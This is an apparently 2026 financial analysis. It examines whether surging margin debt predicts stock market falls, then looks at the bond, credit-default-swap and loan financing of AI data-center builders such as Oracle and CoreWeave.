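The comparison with cash can be worked out from FINRA's table. At the end of June 2026 customers had $217.4 billion in cash accounts and $223.4 billion of cash in margin accounts, or $440.9 billion together. They owed $1,502.1 billion. That is $3.41 of debt for each dollar of cash, up from $2.34 in April 2025. By October the figure was about $3.42, so the cushion was no thicker than in June even though debt had fallen. (Advisor Perspectives' summary says that "credit balances reached $1,025.2 billion" in October. The number is the amount by which debt exceeded cash, not a pile of savings.)

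Real Investment Advice regards this as the most important measure, since investors without cash have to meet a margin call by selling. That reasoning is sound for an individual account but weaker for the whole country, because the people who hold the cash are often not the people who owe the money. Free credit balances also leave out money in banks and money market funds, which investors could use to meet a call. The shrinking cushion is a reason for concern, but the trillion-dollar gap is not an estimate of forced sales.

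#### Share prices and extra borrowing

Part of the growth in margin debt follows share prices. In July 2026 the S&P 500 was about 20% higher than a year earlier. Margin debt rose from $1,022.5 billion to $1,417.2 billion over the same period. If it had grown at the same rate as the index, it would have reached about $1,227 billion. So about $205 billion of the $395 billion increase matched the rise in prices, and the other $190 billion went beyond it.

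That extra $190 billion looks like growing recklessness, but investors with steady habits can produce a similar gap. Take an account with $10,000 of shares and a $5,000 loan. If the shares rise 20%, they are worth $12,000 and the investor's equity is $7,000. An investor who always keeps half the account in borrowed money will now borrow another $2,000 to buy more shares, which leaves $14,000 of shares and a $7,000 loan. The debt has grown by 40%, twice as fast as prices, although the account is no more leveraged than before. In general, if a fraction ℓ of each account is borrowed and prices rise by r, keeping that fraction constant makes debt grow by:

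Growth in debt = r / (1 − ℓ)

With a quarter of each account borrowed, a 20% rise in prices would produce debt growth of 26.7%. The same price rise would explain all of July's 38.6% debt growth only if the average borrower had loans worth 48% of the account, close to the most that Regulation T allows at purchase. Many investors borrow less, so some of the growth probably came from new borrowers or from investors borrowing a larger share of their accounts. Still, the formula shows that debt normally grows faster than prices in a long rise, so faster debt growth alone is not a sign of mania.

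#### Debt against its own trend

Real Investment Advice and Continuum Economics both measured margin debt against its long-run trend but reached different results for 2026. Real Investment Advice fitted a trend to six decades of data and found debt only a few percentage points above it. Continuum Economics found debt "unusually far above trend" in June. Its index combines the size of margin debt relative to GDP, its distance above trend and how long the excess has lasted, and June ranked in the top tenth of the historical range. Continuum Economics stresses that a reading above 90 does not mean a 90% chance of a crash. The result of such an analysis depends heavily on how the analyst draws the trend, because further rapid growth looks normal against a trend fitted to decades of it.

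#### The currency comparison

One widely shared chart compares margin debt with M2, a broad measure of money that includes most bank deposits. *越過 0.52 的歷史紅線*, by the Taiwanese newsletter writer lazybeanz, puts the ratio of margin debt to M2 at 0.52 in February 2026, above what it describes as a historical red line at about 0.5. But M2 was more than $22 trillion at the time and margin debt was $1,253.2 billion, so the ratio was only about 0.06, or 6%.

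The chart's 0.52 is calculated correctly but labeled wrongly. The denominator that fits is currency in circulation, meaning notes and coins, which was $2,431.4 billion that month in FRED's *Monetary Base* series. Dividing $1,253.2 billion by that figure gives 0.515.

The corrected ratio of margin debt to currency has little to do with the stock market. Investors do not buy shares or meet margin calls with banknotes, and foreigners hold a large part of US currency. The ratio was also a very early signal. It passed 0.5 in November 2025, when margin debt was $1,214.3 billion and currency was $2,422.6 billion. The S&P 500 was still setting records 11 months later.

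### The claim of a perfect record

In September, 金融界 relayed an argument that margin debt has a perfect record of predicting steep falls in share prices, and that it rose by at least 65% in a fairly short time on four occasions in the past 30 years. An English version on the trading platform Webull says that whenever margin debt has gone "parabolic", "trouble has soon followed".

| Rise in margin debt | Size of the rise | Fall in the S&P 500 that followed |
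|---|---|---|
| March 1999 to March 2000 | 80% in 12 months | 49% |
| June 2006 to July 2007 | 66% in 13 months | 57% |
| March 2020 to October 2021 | 95% in 19 months | about 25% |
| April 2025 to June 2026 | 77% in 14 months | 11.6% by 20 November 2026 |

The first three cases are real, and the falls were severe. The Nasdaq composite lost 78% after 2000 and a third of its value in 2022. The fourth case is the one in dispute, so the record consists of only three successes. A signal that was right half the time would produce three successes in a row one time in eight.

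Larger surges in margin debt have not been followed by larger falls in share prices either. Debt grew most before the 2022 fall, which was the smallest, and least before the 2008 crisis, when shares fell most. Each fall also had other causes, including the telecom debt bust after 2000 and the collapse of mortgage lending after 2007.

The 65% threshold is just below the smallest of the three earlier surges, which suggests that someone chose it after looking at the results. The rule also allows the period to vary, from 12 months to 19. With a fixed period of 12 months, the three earlier surges would still pass, at 78%, 68% and 72% on Real Investment Advice's figures, but the 2026 surge would not, because its 12-month growth never exceeded 53.7%.

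The 77% rise is measured from the bottom of the tariff panic. By June 2026, margin debt had risen 60% from its January 2025 level, before the panic, and 136% from its October 2023 low, which Dukascopy's *Analysis of FINRA Margin Statistics* puts at $635.3 billion. All three percentages are accurate, but only some of them qualify for the list.

The list also contains no surge before the crash of early 2020, when the S&P 500 lost about a third of its value in five weeks, more than it lost in 2022. It has none before the falls of almost 20% in late 2018 and early 2025 either. Even if every surge came before a fall, many falls came without a surge, so low growth in margin debt would be no reason to feel safe.

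#### Other thresholds and their false alarms

Writers using different rules have issued warnings at different times. Continuum Economics' index rose above 80 in early 2014, when the market at worst stalled. In autumn 2025, Richter's *Stock Market Leverage Blows Out* warned that margin debt had risen 39% since April. FINRA's figures show a 32% rise over those five months, and a 39% rise over the full year to September 2025. Share prices rose for another year after that warning.

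*The Warning Signal That Preceded Every Crash Since 1929 Just Flashed Again*, an article on Investing.com, used the same September 2025 data to predict a major correction within 12 to 24 months. Margin debt had grown 38.5% in a year, 2.2 times as fast as the S&P 500. The correction came 14 months later, in November 2026, so the forecast could fairly be counted as a success. But falls of 10% have happened roughly every two years on average, so a forecast period lasting until late 2027 had a good chance of including one. Selling on the signal would not have helped much either, because even at its November low of about 6,910, the index was 1% above its level at the start of 2026.

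In early 2026, a fall in margin debt also led to a false alarm. Debt dropped 2.0% in February and 2.6% in March. The data vendor ConvexTrade treated this as the first sustained decline since the one that began in November 2021, although FINRA's figures show that debt also fell for three months in a row in early 2025. ConvexTrade took the new decline as a sign that share prices would peak in April or May. Instead, debt grew 23% in the next three months and share prices kept rising.

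### How far debt peaks lead price peaks

Advisor Perspectives measured how long share prices kept rising after investors' debt minus cash peaked. The gap was six months in 2000, four in 2007, four in 2018, two in 2021 and none in 2025. By the same method, which uses month-end prices, the gap in 2026 was at most three months, because debt minus cash peaked in June and the S&P 500 ended October lower than September. Three months would be in the middle of the earlier range. Advisor Perspectives concludes that there have been too few episodes to treat the series as a leading indicator.

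A gap of two or three months gives less warning than it seems to, because investors cannot recognise a peak until a lower figure is published, three weeks after the month it covers. Margin debt peaked in October 2021, and on FINRA's present timetable the lower November total would have appeared in the third week of December, about two weeks before the S&P 500 peaked. Investors had more time in 2026, when the July decline became public in the third week of August and the index did not set its record until October. But they had already seen debt fall for two months earlier that year, and it had turned out to be a false alarm.

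Share prices also sometimes move before margin debt does. Real Investment Advice says that borrowing rises one to three months after share prices rise. Quantpedia's *Can Margin Debt Help Predict SPY’s Growth & Bear Markets?* compared margin debt with a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and found that the two mostly peaked together, and that debt only occasionally turned a few months earlier.

#### The argument from slowing growth

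Paul Ciana, Bank of America's technical strategist, offered a more careful version of the signal in late October 2026. He looks for extreme margin debt growth that has begun to slow, rather than high debt or fast growth alone. EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026) summarised the argument on 27 October. Ehsan (2026) reported the next day in *Wall Street's Borrowing Binge Is Slowing* that the pattern had come before every major market peak since 2000.

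Stephen Suttmeier, who spent 20 years as a technical analyst at the same bank, makes a related case in TrendLabs' *Greed Is Good Actually*. He sees rising margin debt as normal support for a rising market and would worry if debt fell while the S&P 500 rallied, as it did before the peaks of 2000, 2007, 2018, 2019 and late 2021. This rule covers two declines that the 65% rule misses, and it fits 2026 fairly well because the index reached its record with debt below its June peak.

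The S&P 500 closed in a correction less than four weeks after the reports of Ciana's warning appeared. The warning deserves some credit for its timing, but it is one success, and the slowdown Ciana observed was due in good part to the high totals of late 2025. The argument is also hard to use because other analysts read the same pattern as good news. Duprey wrote in early October that if debt edged down from its June peak while share prices held up, investors would be gradually reducing their leverage, a bullish sign. Debt and prices roughly followed that pattern until the end of October, and the market then fell.

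### What statistical tests found

The best-known academic work on the subject, *Margin Credit and Stock Return Predictability* (Deuskar, Kumar and Poland, 2016), studied margin credit, which it defines as the borrowing capacity that margin investors have but do not use. It found that high margin credit came before low returns. The paper is often cited as proof that margin debt predicts returns, but margin credit is close to the opposite of margin debt. In the earlier example, a 20% rise in share prices allowed an investor to borrow another $2,000. If the investor does not borrow it, margin credit rises and margin debt stays the same.

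Deuskar, Kumar and Poland's explanation is that investors who use leverage tend to be well informed, so they may expect trouble when they could borrow more after a rise in prices but choose not to. The version of *Signal on the Margin* published in the *Review of Finance* (2020) also reports that high unused borrowing capacity came before weaker growth in profits, dividends and employment, and before banks tightened their lending. The paper argues that high capacity comes before limits on borrowing and is not a response to them.

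The researchers judged their forecasts by an out-of-sample R², which compares the errors of a forecast made only with earlier data against the errors of simply assuming the past average return:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared errors from the past average)

A value of zero means the forecast is no better than the average, and 100% means it is perfect. The 2016 version reports 7.45% for returns one month ahead and 35.68% for a year ahead. Deuskar, Kumar and Poland (2017) give 7.5% for the monthly forecast, more than twice that of the next best predictor they examined. This is a strong result because monthly share returns are so erratic, and an investor who followed the signal for years might have gained a lot. But more than 92% of the squared error remains, so a forecast for any single month could easily be wrong.

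Margin debt itself did much worse in a simpler test. CXO Advisory's *Aggregate Account Debt/Credit as Stock Market Indicators* took FINRA's data from January 1997 to August 2021, sorted the months into five groups by the change in margin debt, and compared an S&P 500 fund's average return the following month. The averages did not vary systematically across the groups. The test covers only the following month, so it does not rule out a link between extreme debt and a large fall a year later.

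Continuum Economics found that, over the full history, margin debt did not reliably improve forecasts of major falls once the model included valuations and the recent direction of prices. Prolonged high debt seemed somewhat more informative after 1997, but the firm considers the number of separate crashes too small to rely on that result.

Research on credit in general supports the warning more strongly. NBER's *Credit Booms Forecast Sub-Par Performance of Equities* summarizes work by Josh Davis and Alan Taylor on 14 advanced economies between 1870 and 2015. Share returns were unusually low, on average, after bank loans had grown quickly relative to GDP over three years. This evidence covers far more booms than the American margin data, but it concerns all bank lending, and loans for buying shares are a small part of that.

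The tests provide stronger evidence against using margin debt to choose when to sell than against using it to estimate how much forced selling a shock could set off, which is how Continuum Economics recommends reading it. Past declines give some idea of the scale. According to Real Investment Advice, margin debt fell 53% after the 2000 peak, 55% after 2007 and 35% after 2021. At the end of October 2026 it was only 3.6% below its record, so nearly all the borrowed money was still in place when the steep losses of November began.

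## What the bonds of the largest technology companies signal

Margin debt grew by about a fifth in the year to October 2026. The technology companies' own debt, the second warning sign, has grown much faster. Heavy borrowing does not prove that lenders are worried. The evidence for that is the price of the debt, although a bond's price can also fall for reasons unrelated to its issuer.

### Why cash flow no longer covers the building

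According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle more than quadrupled their combined capital spending in five years, from some $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. This is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow (the cash their everyday business brings in) for the first time.

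A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper on ten large technology companies shows how the gap opened. EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) gives averages for those of the ten that build data centers, covering the last quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026.

| Average per quarter | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 197.5 |
| Net new debt | 30.2 |
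| Investment | 196.4 |
| Payments to shareholders | about 26.9 |
| Added to cash holdings | about 4.3 |

The first two lines show the money coming in and the other three show how it was used. Each group totals just under $228 billion. Investment took almost all the operating cash flow, and the new debt roughly matched what the companies paid to shareholders and set aside. Up to the middle of 2026, they could have avoided most of their borrowing by suspending dividends and share buybacks, but that would not be enough once investment exceeds operating cash flow.

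The ten companies' debt still looks modest relative to their assets. The ratio fell from nearly 30% in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026 because their assets grew faster than their debt, while the ratio for other listed US companies stayed near 34%. But many of the new assets are chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus, and this equipment may lose its value long before a 30-year bond falls due. The ratio also leaves out future leases and purchase commitments.

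### What the Federal Reserve's totals include

The Fed examined this borrowing in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, using data up to 28 October. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the main totals. The Fed says the debt funds "advanced computing", which covers the data centers and chips behind AI.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
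|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | New debt tied to advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Debt from earlier years |
| About 31% | Advanced computing's share of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies in 2026 | Bonds of banks, high-yield bonds, older bonds |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt tied to advanced computing and still outstanding in October | Private loans |
| About $800 billion | All debt on the balance sheets of seven large technology companies | Leases not yet begun, guarantees |

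The first figure covers only part of a year but is about five times the $130 billion that borrowers raised in all of 2023. The share of investment-grade issuance was below 6% in 2023. Most of the borrowers are investment-grade technology companies, but Yicai reported that the Fed also found growing use of private debt, project finance and structured credit, which packages loans into securities.

Much of the debt that companies sold in 2026 is also part of the amount outstanding, so adding the $680 billion to the $1.1 trillion would count that debt twice. The 31% is AI companies' share of new bonds in one part of the market in one year, not their share of all corporate debt.

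Other counts differ because they define AI debt differently. The headline figure in the 虎嗅网 article was $335 billion of AI bonds, while EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) cites an estimate of $599 billion for 2026. The difference between these figures is not evidence that AI debt grew.

The $800 billion covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and includes borrowing for other purposes. Sources disagree on when the total reaches that level. Fed governor Michael Barr said on 16 November that it should pass $800 billion before the end of the year, but EconoTimes reports that it had done so by the end of June. Barr's estimate is the more cautious one to quote.

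### Splitting a bond's fall into two parts

A company bond loses value if either the Treasury yield or its credit spread rises. Duration measures by how much: it is roughly the percentage that the price loses when the yield rises by one percentage point. The rule is:

Price change in % ≈ −duration × (change in Treasury yield + change in credit spread)

A ten-year bond that pays 6% has a duration of about 7.5. If its yield rises by half a point, its price falls by about 3.75% (7.5 × 0.5).

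| Change in Treasury yield | Change in credit spread | Price change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | none | −3.75% | Interest rates rose |
| none | +0.5 points | −3.75% | Investors wanted more for holding this company's debt |
| +0.8 points | −0.3 points | −3.75% | Rates rose and the company's standing improved |

The rule slightly overstates large losses. An exact calculation for the ten-year bond gives a fall of 3.6%.

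A headline about falling AI bonds could therefore describe any of these cases, including the last, in which investors have grown more confident in the company. For example, the SpaceX bond dropped from 99 to 94 cents on the dollar over 15 days in the summer, but its price alone does not show how much of the loss was specific to SpaceX, because Treasury yields may have risen over the same period.

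The cause of a higher yield makes little difference to the company when it next borrows, since it pays the whole yield. It matters a good deal to the lender, because an investor who holds the bond to maturity gets back its face value even if interest rates rise, but may not if the company defaults.

A typical investment-grade bond that lost value in the six months between the Fed's two reports of 2026 did so mainly because government yields had risen. Yicai reported that Treasury yields rose markedly over that period, while investment-grade spreads changed little and high-yield spreads rose slightly. The comparison starts on 23 April, when the data end in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of May.

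The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) attributes higher long-term yields to inflation and worries about government finances, neither of which concerns whether Meta or Oracle can repay its debts.

### What the strongest borrowers pay

Most hyperscalers are rated between A and AA, well inside investment grade. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, investors placed orders for $125 billion, according to the business school publication IESE Insight. Meta paid 0.98 percentage points more than the US government on its 30-year bond and 1.10 points more on its 40-year bond.

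That sale is a useful yardstick for later ones. Investors' orders, known as the order book, came to 4.2 times the size of Meta's sale. A shrinking multiple suggests that buyers are becoming scarce, though investors often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to get only a part. A more reliable measure is the new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond compared with the same company's existing bonds. If a company's ten-year bonds already yield 6.0% and it has to offer 6.1% on a new one, the concession is 0.1 percentage points. A company that must offer a larger concession at each sale is selling more bonds than investors want at existing yields, even if its credit rating has not changed.

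Low spreads leave lenders little protection. A 30-year bond has a duration of about 14, so its price falls by about 14% when its yield rises by one percentage point. Someone who bought Meta's 30-year bond at a spread of 0.98 percentage points earned that much more a year than on a Treasury bond. A rise of 0.07 points in the spread would lower the bond's price enough to cancel a year of that extra income (0.98 ÷ 14).

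By the autumn of 2026, investors had become more cautious about lending to the largest cloud companies. They wanted yields 0.6 percentage points higher than those of similarly rated borrowers, and the cost of insuring the cloud companies' debt was rising. A premium of that size makes data centers more expensive to finance, but a large, profitable company can still borrow, and the premium does not suggest that investors expect Microsoft to default.

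### Oracle as the test of a weaker large borrower

Oracle has less financial flexibility than the others. At the end of August 2026, it owed $155.9 billion and had $36.4 billion in cash, according to *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026). 凤凰网 reported in July that half of Oracle's future revenue depended on OpenAI, which had never made a profit.

In July, S&P Global cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. 赵 writes in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that S&P had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend upfront on AI. At the time, Moody's rated Oracle one notch higher, at Baa2, with a negative outlook, meaning a cut was more likely than an upgrade.

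#### What the default swaps imply

The clearest measure of investors' worry about Oracle is the price of its credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if Oracle defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at 385 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $385,000 a year.

The fee also gives a rough chance of default. If s is the yearly fee as a fraction of the debt and R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default, then over five years:

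Chance of default ≈ 1 − e^(−5s ÷ (1 − R))

Traders usually assume that lenders recover 40%. The last column below uses that assumption.

| Date in 2026 | Oracle's five-year swap, basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 198 | 15% |
| Late August | about 218 | 17% |
| 25 November | 377 | 27% |
| 4 December | 385 | 27% |

The figure for late August is calculated from Duprey's statement that the price rose 73% in the three months to 25 November. For that day, 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives 356 basis points. The article appeared in the morning in China, which was the previous evening in New York, so the two prices probably come from successive trading days. 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026), using prices from the data company Markit, confirms the December record.

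The 27% figure is not a forecast. Historically, only a few percent of companies with Oracle's rating have defaulted within five years. Swap sellers charge extra for taking the risk, which pushes the price above the expected loss. Some buyers may also use Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against a fall in AI debt generally, since investors treat Oracle as their gauge of AI risk. The price has almost doubled since July, and that rise is more informative than the level.

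#### Oracle's yield, divided

On 4 December Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. Judging by the price of Oracle's five-year credit default swap, about 3.85 points of that yield reflect Oracle's credit risk, and the remaining 4.6 or so reflect the general level of interest rates. The swap covers the same five years as the bond, so its price should be close to the bond's credit spread. In July the swap price and the spread on Oracle's bond due in 2036 were nearly equal, at 2.03 and 2.05 points. Subtracting the ten-year Treasury yield of 5.02% from the 8.47% gives a lower credit spread of 3.45 points, but that compares a five-year bond with a ten-year one.

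The credit part was therefore large, and it was the part that had grown. The swap price rose by about 1.8 percentage points from 20 July to 4 December. A spread increase of that size would cause a loss of about 7% on a five-year bond with a duration of about 4, before any effect of higher Treasury yields.

#### How close Oracle is to trouble

Oracle's accounts look less alarming than its swaps. In the quarter to the end of August, it spent $28.5 billion on capital projects. That was $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in, which implies an operating cash flow of about $23.1 billion. Oracle can pay its $1.4 billion interest bill many times over, but it can't pay for its building program without new money.

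Even that shortfall may shrink. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion over the full financial year, so its spending would average $21 billion to $22 billion in each of the remaining three quarters, slightly less than the first quarter's operating cash flow. One quarter is weak evidence for this projection, and Oracle's finance chief declined to say when the company would again take in more cash than it spends.

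Higher yields also raise a company's interest costs only gradually, because the interest on its existing bonds is fixed. Oracle pays $1.4 billion in interest a quarter, or about 3.6% a year on its total debt. Borrowing $10 billion at that rate costs $360 million a year, compared with $847 million at 8.47%. The damage depends on how much Oracle has to borrow or refinance before its yields fall.

A cut to high yield would cause a more sudden problem. When a company loses its investment-grade rating, becoming what investors call a fallen angel, funds restricted to investment-grade bonds may have to sell its debt. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's US investment-grade index in July, more than any other nonfinancial company.

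A downgrade by S&P alone would not push Oracle out of that index, which uses the middle of three agencies' ratings. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, wrote in July that a fall to high yield was not imminent but would depend, over the medium to long term, on whether Oracle carried out its plans and earned money from them. The price of insuring Oracle's debt has risen much further since then. *International Financing Review*, which Duprey cites, found that late-November swap prices for both Oracle and SpaceX implied ratings deep in high yield, although the agencies still rated both companies investment grade.

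### Why the market average stayed calm

The Fed's findings seem to contradict all this. Investment-grade spreads had changed little, and corporate spreads in general were below their long-run median, so lenders were accepting less than usual for the risk of default. Part of the explanation is that one company's trouble has little effect on an average. Suppose the US investment-grade market is worth a round $8 trillion. Oracle's $117 billion would be about 1.5% of it. If Oracle's spread rose by 1.8 percentage points and no other changed, the average would rise by less than 0.03 points.

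The Fed's data also stopped on 28 October, before the steepest part of the stock market's fall. Oracle's shares lost about 26% in the month before Duprey wrote on 28 November, and the swap records of 25 November and 4 December both came after the Fed's cut-off. Confidence in Oracle clearly worsened after that cut-off, but this does not show that spreads rose across the whole investment-grade market. Someone testing the NOWnews warning would need to look for a broad rise in spreads, including on the bonds of banks, food companies and utilities.

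Low average spreads do not prove safety either. In early 2007 the average US investment-grade spread was under one percentage point, and by the end of 2008 it was above six. The ECB's November review includes a box on what would happen in the euro area if unusually low corporate spreads returned to more normal levels. The lower the spread at the start, the sooner a rise wipes out the lender's extra income, as in the Meta example. The Fed's finding is therefore good evidence that lenders were not panicking at the end of October, but it does not reliably show whether they were charging enough.

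### Too many bonds or fear of default

Heavy supply can raise a company's spread even if nobody expects it to default. Many funds limit how much they hold of one company or industry, and AI borrowers now sell nearly a third of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies. To attract buyers for more, they have to offer higher yields. Fear of default, by contrast, tends to raise spreads much more for weak borrowers than for strong ones. It also tends to move credit default swap prices as well as bond yields, and to rise or fall with news about revenue.

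For the strongest hyperscalers, the supply of their bonds probably explains most of the extra yield. Investors were charging them more than other companies with the same ratings, as one would expect if portfolios were filling up with the same few companies' bonds. The price of credit default swaps on their debt rose in October, which suggests some concern about credit too, though lenders who already hold a lot of the debt may also buy swaps to reduce their exposure.

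These borrowers have also looked for buyers abroad. Selling bonds in euros spreads the supply over more buyers, which should reduce the concession a company has to pay on its dollar bonds. It also spreads the possible losses to euro area investors. *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that these investors are directly exposed to a sudden fall in AI valuations through the euro debt that companies issued to fund AI infrastructure. *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), a box in the ECB's review, discusses the implications for investors, and *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) covers AI debt more broadly.

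SpaceX's swap is harder to interpret. It cost 2.96% a year on 25 November, which implies about a 22% chance of default within five years by the same formula. Yet in its first quarter as a listed company, SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash, more than enough to repay its total liabilities of $65.5 billion. It also spent $18.4 billion on capital projects that quarter, and at that rate the cash would last about five quarters if nothing else came in. Buyers of five-year protection may be thinking of debt that SpaceX has yet to take on.

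For Oracle, the evidence points more strongly to credit risk. S&P cut its rating, and its swap price rose far more than the average spread, which hardly moved. On 4 December, immediately after reports of a revenue shortfall at OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer, the swap rose by 21 basis points and the shares fell 7.8%. The reports cast doubt on the income Oracle is counting on to repay its bonds, but did not add to the supply of those bonds. Swaps cost much more for companies with weaker finances that face the same doubt. On 25 November, the swap of the neocloud CoreWeave cost 13.14% a year, more than three times as much as Oracle's.

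## What the debt of smaller AI cloud companies signals

Unlike Oracle, neoclouds have no older business whose profits can pay their interest. They borrow most of the money for their chips, so they are among the first to suffer when lenders become wary. In the autumn of 2026, the bonds of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, fell to prices that usually mean investors fear a default. However, those prices apply to only part of CoreWeave's debt, and the bonds had fallen that far before the crisis at Nvidia that some commentators blamed for the drop.

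### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A neocloud, or smaller AI cloud company, usually starts by signing a contract to rent computing power to an AI developer or a larger cloud company for several years. It takes that contract to lenders, who lend most of the cost of the chips and take the chips and the customer's payments as collateral. The neocloud uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan, and keeps what is left.

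The debt has to shrink at least as fast as the chips lose value. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan, repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, and the chips lose $20 million of value a year. After three years it owes $32 million against chips worth $40 million. If it had sold an $80 million bond due all at once in the sixth year, it would still owe $80 million against the same chips. When the bond came due, it would have to borrow again to repay it unless it had saved enough of its rental income.

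Nobody knows how quickly the present generation of chips will lose value. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. If those prices last, the collateral is worth more than in the example. But rents are high because computing power is scarce, and the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to expand the supply.

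### What CoreWeave owes

CoreWeave owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). That was more than twice the $21.6 billion it had owed nine months earlier. 虎嗅网's *CoreWeave，撕开了AI算力债务狂欢的第一道裂缝* (2026) breaks down the $35.6 billion the company owed at the end of June.

| Type of debt | June 2026, $ billion | Collateral |
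|---|---|---|
| Delayed-draw term loans, which CoreWeave takes out in stages as it builds | 13.6 | Chips and customer contracts |
| Equipment finance | 5.1 | The equipment |
| Senior notes and convertible bonds | 16.6 | None |

Some accounts quote $72 billion for the same date. That figure is CoreWeave's total liabilities, which include leases and customers' advance payments.

Interest has been roughly a quarter of CoreWeave's revenue for the past year, so the two have grown at about the same rate. The 2025 revenue below is calculated from the company's reported growth of 168%, and the figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

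| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Interest, $ million | Interest as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about 1,370 | 310 | 23% |
| April to June 2026 | 2,575 | 640 | 25% |
| July to September 2026 | 3,660 | 846 | 23% |

The steady share is not very reassuring, because the rest of CoreWeave's revenue does not cover its other costs. Its operating income in the third quarter was $207 million, about a quarter of its interest bill, and it lost $709 million overall. It also expects to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion, so it needs outside funding to keep building at that rate.

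More of CoreWeave's funding now comes from its customers. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes customers as the company's key lender. CoreWeave expects to collect about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. Prepayments reduce its need to borrow, but CoreWeave will later have to supply the computing power without further payment.

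A few customers account for much of CoreWeave's business. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, and in 2025 CoreWeave signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI and up to $14.2 billion with Meta. By the end of September 2026, it had $132.5 billion in contracted future revenue. Lenders can rely on that revenue only to the extent that the customers can pay, so December's reports of a revenue shortfall at OpenAI matter for CoreWeave as well as for Oracle.

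### Why CoreWeave can borrow at 7% while its bonds yield 15%

The bond at the center of the October sell-off is an unsecured CoreWeave bond due in 2032, which the company sold in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675%. On 14 October the yield passed 15% after two days of selling, and CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). At a 15% yield, the bond would be worth about 80 cents on the dollar. High inflation figures had pushed the ten-year Treasury yield briefly above 5.30% that day, but Treasury yields can explain only part of the increase of more than five percentage points in the bond's yield since June, because they would have had to start from almost zero to explain all of it.

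CoreWeave still pays only the fixed 9.625% set on this bond in June. Its average interest rate across all its debt was 7.9% at the end of September, down 2.5 percentage points from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *CoreWeave高管在电话会上表示 截至第三财季末 公司全业务的加权平均债务成本为7.9%* (2026). On $46.9 billion of debt, that is $3.7 billion in interest a year. If CoreWeave had to refinance all of it at 15%, annual interest would rise to $7.0 billion, nearly half its annual revenue at the third quarter's pace.

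CoreWeave doesn't have to do that soon. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts on 10 November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. It planned a loan backed by customer contracts instead, and early talks pointed to a rate of 7% to 7.5%.

The two rates differ because the project lenders are paid before the bondholders. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements clause by clause. Each project's income goes into a separate account and repays that project's loan before any of it reaches the parent company. The parent has to pay the interest on the unsecured bonds and any project costs the lenders did not cover.

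If a project earns $100 million a year and owes its lenders $80 million, the parent receives the other $20 million. If income then drops by 10%, the lenders still get their $80 million but the parent gets only $10 million. Holders of the unsecured bonds are therefore exposed to a shortfall well before the project lenders are. Each new contract-backed loan also gives secured lenders first claim on more of CoreWeave's income, so CoreWeave's success in getting these loans may hurt the unsecured bondholders.

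Repayments are due well before 2032. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that between 43% and 62% of the principal due in 2027 is not part of the seven loans, so the parent company must repay it. This repayment is the part of CoreWeave's plan that depends most on prepayments arriving on time.

### From a yield to a default rate

A rough rule turns a bond's credit spread into a yearly chance of default:

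Yearly default rate ≈ credit spread ÷ share of the money lost in a default

Debt that yields 15% when Treasuries yield 5% has a spread of 10 percentage points. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, the usual assumption, that spread implies a default rate of 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17% a year. At that rate, lenders lose an average of 10% a year to defaults, which the extra yield just offsets.

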